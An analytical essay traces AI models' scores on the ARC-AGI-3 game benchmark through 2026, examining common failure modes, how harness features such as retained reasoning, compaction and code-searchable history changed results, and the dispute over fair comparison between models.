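Recordings of the games contain more information than the scores. On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize says its staff wrote down the correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors.

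The most common failure was **seeing an effect without understanding its purpose**. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth step, Opus had identified the key that turned the container, and by its sixth, the key that poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan for copying the picture.

The models mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the game ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

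In ka59, Opus played as if clicking teleported its character. This was a mistake, but level 1 could be solved despite it, and Opus completed the level in 37 actions. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus treated its earlier success as confirmation, kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

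The cd82 example counts against the simplest version of the perception argument, since Opus identified what the keys did and still couldn't play the game. The Breakout mistake in ls20 may have been partly a failure of perception, because a model that couldn't detect from the digits that the blue shape appeared twice would have had little basis for inferring a key and a door.

The analysis also has weaknesses. ARC Prize doesn't report how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize studied the model in a separate mode that asked for more explanation, where it may have played differently. A model that keeps reopening questions it has already answered may be doing so because it has lost its earlier reasoning, a possibility OpenAI investigated in July.

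### The case for a minimal common harness

A harness is software that feeds a model observations, keeps its history and passes on its actions. For its official scores, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and the same very simple harness, with no tools. The harness carried the model's whole reply forward to the next turn, so a model could leave notes for itself.

ARC Prize mainly argues that a person who has played the public games can write advice about them into a harness, so Chollet's concern about developers' knowledge applies to harnesses too. To show an extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It refuses to put any public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

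The same concern applies to help that isn't specific to one game. A harness could include instructions to look for a status bar, test each key once and expect later levels to add new rules. These would help throughout ARC-AGI-3 but perhaps nowhere else. People at the testing centre managed without such advice, so Chollet thinks a truly general system should too. Using the same harness for every model also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

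ARC Prize didn't object to research on harnesses and created a separate community leaderboard for it. It expected the best general ideas to end up inside the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first added through prompts and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do.

The experimental evidence for this policy is weaker than the argument. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize draws two conclusions:

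- Reading the frames isn't what limits the models, since the right harness lets them succeed with the same input format.
- Harnesses built for known games don't carry over to new ones.

The result on tr87 doesn't fit the second conclusion. That game was not among the three the researchers had worked with, so unless they had seen the variant some other way, the harness carried over to a new game. The Decoder describes tr87 as a known game, but this doesn't match the account in *ARC-AGI-3* of how the researchers built the harnesses. The failure on bp35 shows only that the harness didn't help on every game.

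The first conclusion is also too strong. The Duke harness let the model run Python on its record of past frames. Like the Python interpreter that helped GPT-OSS-120B on ARC-AGI-2, this gave the model a new way to read the same input. The improvement on tr87 could have come from better perception, memory, planning or some combination.

Chollet's argument is strongest against harnesses that contain advice about ARC. It is less convincing against general features, such as keeping earlier reasoning or summarising a long history, because these contain no knowledge of the games and companies already build them into their products. The minimal harness excluded both kinds of help. A person playing level 4 can remember why a plan failed on level 2, while a language model has access only to what the harness has kept.

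## July to December 2026: Memory, state descriptions and the rise on ARC-AGI-3

Between March and December 2026, the best score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games rose from about 0.5% to 100%. The models improved, but researchers also changed what a model could remember between moves, how it received each frame and whether it could run code. Some of these changes multiplied a model's score without changing its weights.

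Most of the experiments used the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones and can be studied beforehand. With the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so public scores are a poor estimate of performance on hidden games.

### What the official harness discarded

These scores puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. In July, OpenAI reviewed some of Sol's attempts and traced much of the trouble to two features of the harness.

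A reasoning model writes private reasoning before each visible reply. The official harness kept the replies but deleted the reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 frames. In a 150-move game, Sol would have lost most of the record before the end.

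OpenAI replaced both features with settings that any customer can use:

- **Retained reasoning** keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can read its earlier thoughts.
- **Compaction** replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, and the model continues from there.

Together they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

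Neither setting contains any information about ARC, so the improvement is good evidence that forgetting caused a large part of Sol's low score. It didn't cause all of it, since even with both settings Sol scored less than the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester on the same games.

### Chollet's reply and the problem of parity

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted settings of this kind. He allowed general settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to everyone, but ruled out harnesses that developers make for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

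The common harness may already have treated companies unequally. There was a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface offered. If so, the harness put Sol's developer at a disadvantage.

The comparison in The Decoder's headline has a different weakness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, about four times the previous record of 7.8%. That record was set on the semi-private games, so Opus 5's score probably was too. If so, Sol's 38.3% on the public games doesn't show that it had overtaken Opus 5.

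### Schema: writing the rules as a program

OpenAI's settings let a model keep its theories about a game but did not affect how it expressed them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness that requires the model to write its theory as a program and test it.

They divide the work into two problems. "State grounding" means turning the cells of a frame into objects, variables and relations that the model can track. "Mechanism discovery" means finding out how each action changes that state. The model does both itself, so Schema doesn't give it an object list that could reveal part of the rule, as ARGA's lists could for GPT-4.

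Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, describe how Schema's tools work:

1. The model writes a function that takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid.
2. A tool checks the function's predictions against the recorded moves.
3. The model corrects the function where a prediction was wrong.
4. A search tries sequences of moves inside the function, shortest first, until it finds one that should reach the goal.

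In the game ls20, the function might start with a rule that "up" moves the orange and blue square by one tile and shortens the yellow bar. When the square lands on the plus sign, the blue key at the edge of the screen also changes. The function does not predict this, so the model has to add a rule for the plus sign. It can then plan a route that gives the key the right shape before the square reaches the door.

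The search can try thousands of routes without lowering the score, since RHAE counts only moves in the real game.

Zeng and colleagues report 95.35% on the public games with Sol, and 98.98% with a combination of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. ARC Prize has not verified either score. Both scores also depend on reruns, because Schema repeats any game on which it scores below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and keeps the better result.

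A rule like this raises scores even if the second run is no better on average. If a system has an even chance of scoring 100% or 0% on each game, it averages 50% with one run and 75% under Schema's rule. But a second run can't account for most of the difference between 13.3% and 95.35%.

### PRO-LONG: searching the full history with code

Fox and colleagues at Duke University wanted to see how much a model could do with a much simpler addition. Their method, PRO-LONG, won first place in the paper track of the 2026 ARC Prize, according to Faisal.

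After every action, the software adds an entry to a text file. The entry records the action, the level, the score, a summary of the model's plan and the complete resulting frame, with one character per cell. The software never shortens or deletes entries. For one game the file grew to over 320,000 lines, far more than a model can read at once, so the model searches it with code. For example, it can find every point where the score changed to learn which actions mattered.

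Fox and colleagues compared this with the same coding agent without the file, which could still run Python and save its own notes. They allowed each agent 500 actions per game. These are the results for GPT-5.5 on the public games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No history file, all tools | 24.0% |
| History file, reading only | 23.1% |
| History file, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| The same, plus Python | 38.3% |
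| The same, plus tools for writing files | 41.2% |

The large gain came from combining a complete history with Python. When GPT-5.5 could only read the history, it did no better than the agent that had Python and no history file.

The model's own notes mattered little once it had the history file. When Fox and colleagues erased the agent's workspace after every turn, the score fell by half a point to 40.7% with the file, and from 24.0% to 19.9% without it.

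The benefit also varied by game, as one would expect if memory were the cause. In sb26 and cd82, the current frame contains most of what the player needs, and the file made little difference. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all five runs with the file and averaged 34.2% without it. The model wrote its own simulation of the game without being asked to, and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves.

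PRO-LONG, using Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions, scored 94.6% in a single pass through the public games. It received every frame as text, so the result counts against the idea that text grids are still the main obstacle for the best models.

But the model could also use Python to pick out objects, measure distances and compare frames. Like the interpreter that helped GPT-OSS-120B on ARC-AGI-2, this may have made up for trouble reading the grid directly. PRO-LONG shows that a strong model can build a better representation for itself when it has the tools, but the model may still need that representation.

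### Other high scores on the public games

By late summer, several quite different systems had nearly perfect public scores. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100% for AVO, an agent system that completed all 183 levels with Opus 5 as its model. AVO was first used to speed up programs on graphics processors. It has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent stops making progress.

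NVIDIA presents this as a rise from 30% to 100%. The lower figure is probably Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, which came from hidden games, while the 100% came from easier public ones. If so, part of the rise is due to the easier games.

*VISTA* (2026) describes a system that works from images. After each action, the model receives only the final frame, but it can go back to any earlier image at full quality. VISTA reached a perfect or nearly perfect score without having the model write a program of the game, so writing one isn't necessary to score that high. PRO-LONG and VISTA both give the model access to an intact record of the past, PRO-LONG as text and VISTA as images.

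ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three more public scores of 99% or higher from July, at total costs between $400 and $2,986. The scores are self-reported. Other entries show that memory and code don't guarantee success. DreamTeam, which also built an executable model of each game, scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000, and OpenClaw scored 5.2% with memory and code execution tools. Differences between the underlying models may explain much of the gap in scores.

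It is usually hard to tell which part of such a system produced its results. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, acknowledges this about an earlier agent, which combined all three ideas in the title.

### Sarbloh: changing how a frame is described

Banwait's Sarbloh study is the most direct test of representation on ARC-AGI-3. Banwait argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well a model plays, and began by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in different forms:

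| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, plus Python | 6 |

The human baseline is about 10. The reported differences are large, but Banwait ran the test only once, on a single tutorial level, and doesn't explain why one trial produced ranges such as "200 to 300". The last step also added a programming tool, so it changed more than the description of the frame.

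The advantage of pictures contrasts with the results on the static puzzles, where models did much worse with pictures than with text. The type of answer may explain the difference. A static puzzle requires a complete grid, while in ls20 the answer is a key press, so a rough idea of where things are may be enough.

In another test, on a harder level of ls20, Gemini failed with only screenshots but finished in six actions when Banwait added a briefing on the objects' roles and the game's mechanics. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had only misperceived the scene. Gemini could evidently plan once it knew the rules, but working out the rules is most of the challenge in ARC-AGI-3, and the briefing removed that work along with any trouble in seeing the objects.

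### From 3 points to 25

No one can write such briefings by hand for hidden games, so Banwait wrote a program to produce them. To design it, Banwait compared a baseline with eight other ways of presenting the opening frames of two games, ls20 and r11l. A rubric gave up to 28 points for things such as identifying the player's piece, the goal, the hazards and a winning plan. These are five of the nine presentations:

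| Presentation | Points, of 28 | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: every cell as text, with lists of colours and objects | 3 | 3,500 |
| Simplified map | 8 | 100 |
| Computed geometric relations | 15 | 240 |
| Guesses about each object's role, with a test for each | 20 | 380 |
| Map, relations and guesses together | 25 | 370 |

The baseline already included a list of objects, but no account of how they were related or what they might be for. The full briefing for ls20 adds that the large blue shape at the edge of the screen, if turned and shrunk, exactly matches the small one inside the black box. It also includes a guess that the square is the player and a suggestion to press an arrow key to check.

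Banwait's design rule is to present as fact only what code can measure, and everything else as a guess that one action can test. This is sensible for a game scored on the number of actions taken, because a wrong guess wastes only one move, while a false "fact" can mislead the model for a whole level.

The rubric is weaker evidence than the jump from 3 to 25 suggests. Banwait wrote it, applied it without blinding and developed the presentations on the same two games. It is also partly circular, because it gives points for identifying the player, the goal and the move counter, and the best presentations print guesses about all three.

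On 23 other public games, the program's guesses were much less reliable. It identified the player's piece in 6 of 14 keyboard games and the move counter in 10 of 20 games. Of the 29 objects it expected to respond to a click, only 7 did. It reconstructed the grids perfectly, but this was expected because the input was exact.

### Did the briefing help Sarbloh play?

In its best-known public result, Sarbloh solved 143 of 183 levels in 8.2 hours and scored 59.4%, using an open model on one graphics processor. Banwait had switched off the briefing and the map for that run, so the result is not evidence that either one helps.

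A run with both switched on scored 63.5%, four points higher than the run without the briefing. This comparison is the study's closest to a direct test of the briefing during play, but it rests on one run of each kind, and other settings may have differed. The agent could write Python in both runs, so without the briefing it may have computed many of the same relations itself.

Banwait also attributes 72% of the points lost in the first run to misperception, but this figure is the share lost on levels that Sarbloh never finished or never reached. In one case, the agent declared the game vc33 unsolvable after 739 actions and then took another 1,240. Banwait calls such errors perceptual, but a false belief about a game's rules could equally be a failure of reasoning.

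Early versions of Sarbloh scored at most 0.27% on the hidden games of the offline contest. Running the model faster, which matters under a nine-hour limit, raised the score to 5.14%, and later changes raised it to 6.06%. Keeping lasting records of the agent's goals, plans, hypotheses and findings raised it to 10.98%. The final rise, to 16.53%, came with a submission that added the full perception program but also changed how the agent remembered levels and dropped old messages.

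So better descriptions of the frame may have helped on hidden games, but they can't explain the whole last step, and most of the improvement came earlier. The gap between 63.5% on public games and 16.53% on hidden games also suggests that other systems' public scores may be poor evidence of how well they would do on hidden games.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize published results that isolate the effect of memory better than any of these studies, and it used semi-private games. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two setups. The Standard harness, as defined in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, as in OpenAI's July test.

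ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize describes no difference in how the two harnesses present the frames, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort seems to come from memory rather than the format of the grid. Reasoning more on each turn hardly changed Astra's results with the adapter but improved them a lot without it, which makes sense if Astra then had to reconstruct the game every turn.

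The one exception is that Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning under the Standard harness. Without private reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The run's high cost, nearly $50,000, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Memory and representation partly overlap here, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning also loses its own description of the scene, such as which cells form the player and what the bar at the edge means. The adapter lets the model keep that description instead of deriving it again from thousands of characters.

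### Astra's shorthand

Astra's notes give examples of such descriptions. In the public game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Astra recorded one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colour numbers. Another note listed the screen coordinates of the control for each operation. In wa30, Astra kept track of the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

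ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand that Astra developed as it played. Other models had done something similar, but Astra's notes were more precise and contained more information. Astra made its own small rule language by naming the things and actions that mattered in each game, without a programmer listing the operations in advance as Wind did for icecuber.

When ARC Prize ran it with PRO-LONG, Astra wrote software for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added programs for fighting and for moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against the real frames. ARC Prize warns that such results measure the model together with its tools, which the human testers did not have.

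### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. Instead, the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

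By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learned these games with less experience than the typical successful player, a reversal from March, when the best models scored under 1%. The measure doesn't account for what Astra knew before it started, and Fox and colleagues note that models released after ARC-AGI-3 may have an advantage on it.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses for finishing.

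### The December results

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal reports new scores for commercial models, presumably on the semi-private games. Here they are with the earlier hidden-set scores:

| Date | Model | Standard or earlier official harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
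| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Harnesses can't explain the whole rise, because the best score in the Standard column, which uses a minimal harness and no tools, went from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months. The ranking of the models also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score with the adapter.

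The offline contest is stricter. Entries run on a single graphics processor without internet access and have nine hours to play all the games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Its June entry, The Duck, had won the first interim prize with 1.21%, according to Banwait. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48% on the public games, which are easier, so Tufa's winning system probably does better on the hidden games than an ordinary person would. Nobody reached the target for the $700,000 grand prize.

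Faisal doesn't explain how the winning system works. According to ARC Prize, The Duck could in June view the board as an image, as text or through a tool that picks out regions, and it switched between them as needed. Tufa Labs said that hand-made tools had worsened the model's performance and that the gains came from images and better base models. That is nearly the opposite of Banwait's approach, but The Duck scored only about 1%, which is weak evidence about which tools help.

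### Confound or part of the system?

ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and a developer's harness confounds that comparison. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, which supplies everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down.

OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that the fairest settings are those people use in practice. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so deleting that reasoning tests them in a condition that never occurs in its products. The human testers could remember why they had made their earlier moves. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Astra's results on hidden games have since supported its argument. The technology site Noqta adds that no harness is neutral, because every rule about what to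 delete or keep favours some models over others.

Still, "harness" covers very different kinds of help. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that a harness may show a game as images, symbolic grids, summaries of objects or lists of changes, and may let the model run code. Each choice can mean that the developer solves part of the problem instead of the model.

Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom help works well for extreme cases. Retained reasoning is useful for almost any long task, so it counts as a general setting. Sarbloh's briefing is custom help because it focuses on move counters, lives and inventories, which are common in these games and rare elsewhere.

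PRO-LONG is harder to classify. A strict reading of the rule might exclude it because it is separate software, but it contains no theory about the games. Fox and colleagues also tested it on NetHack, a much longer dungeon game. Over five successive attempts, GPT-5.6's average best progress was 24.5% with the history file and 13.5% without it, which is good evidence that the method isn't specific to ARC.

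Under Chollet's formula, anything a harness contains about the tasks counts as prior knowledge. Measuring the model and harness together is still fair if the result is not credited to the model alone. ARC Prize now reports separately labeled scores for the model alone and for the model with a harness, so it does not have to choose between them.

### After ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but did not call it AGI. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

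That fits awkwardly with its own definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a person can as efficiently as a person can. Astra meets the efficiency part in 55 games, if one counts only moves, and the remaining question is now mostly whether it can acquire the full range of skills that a person can.

ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The test will target what its designers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.
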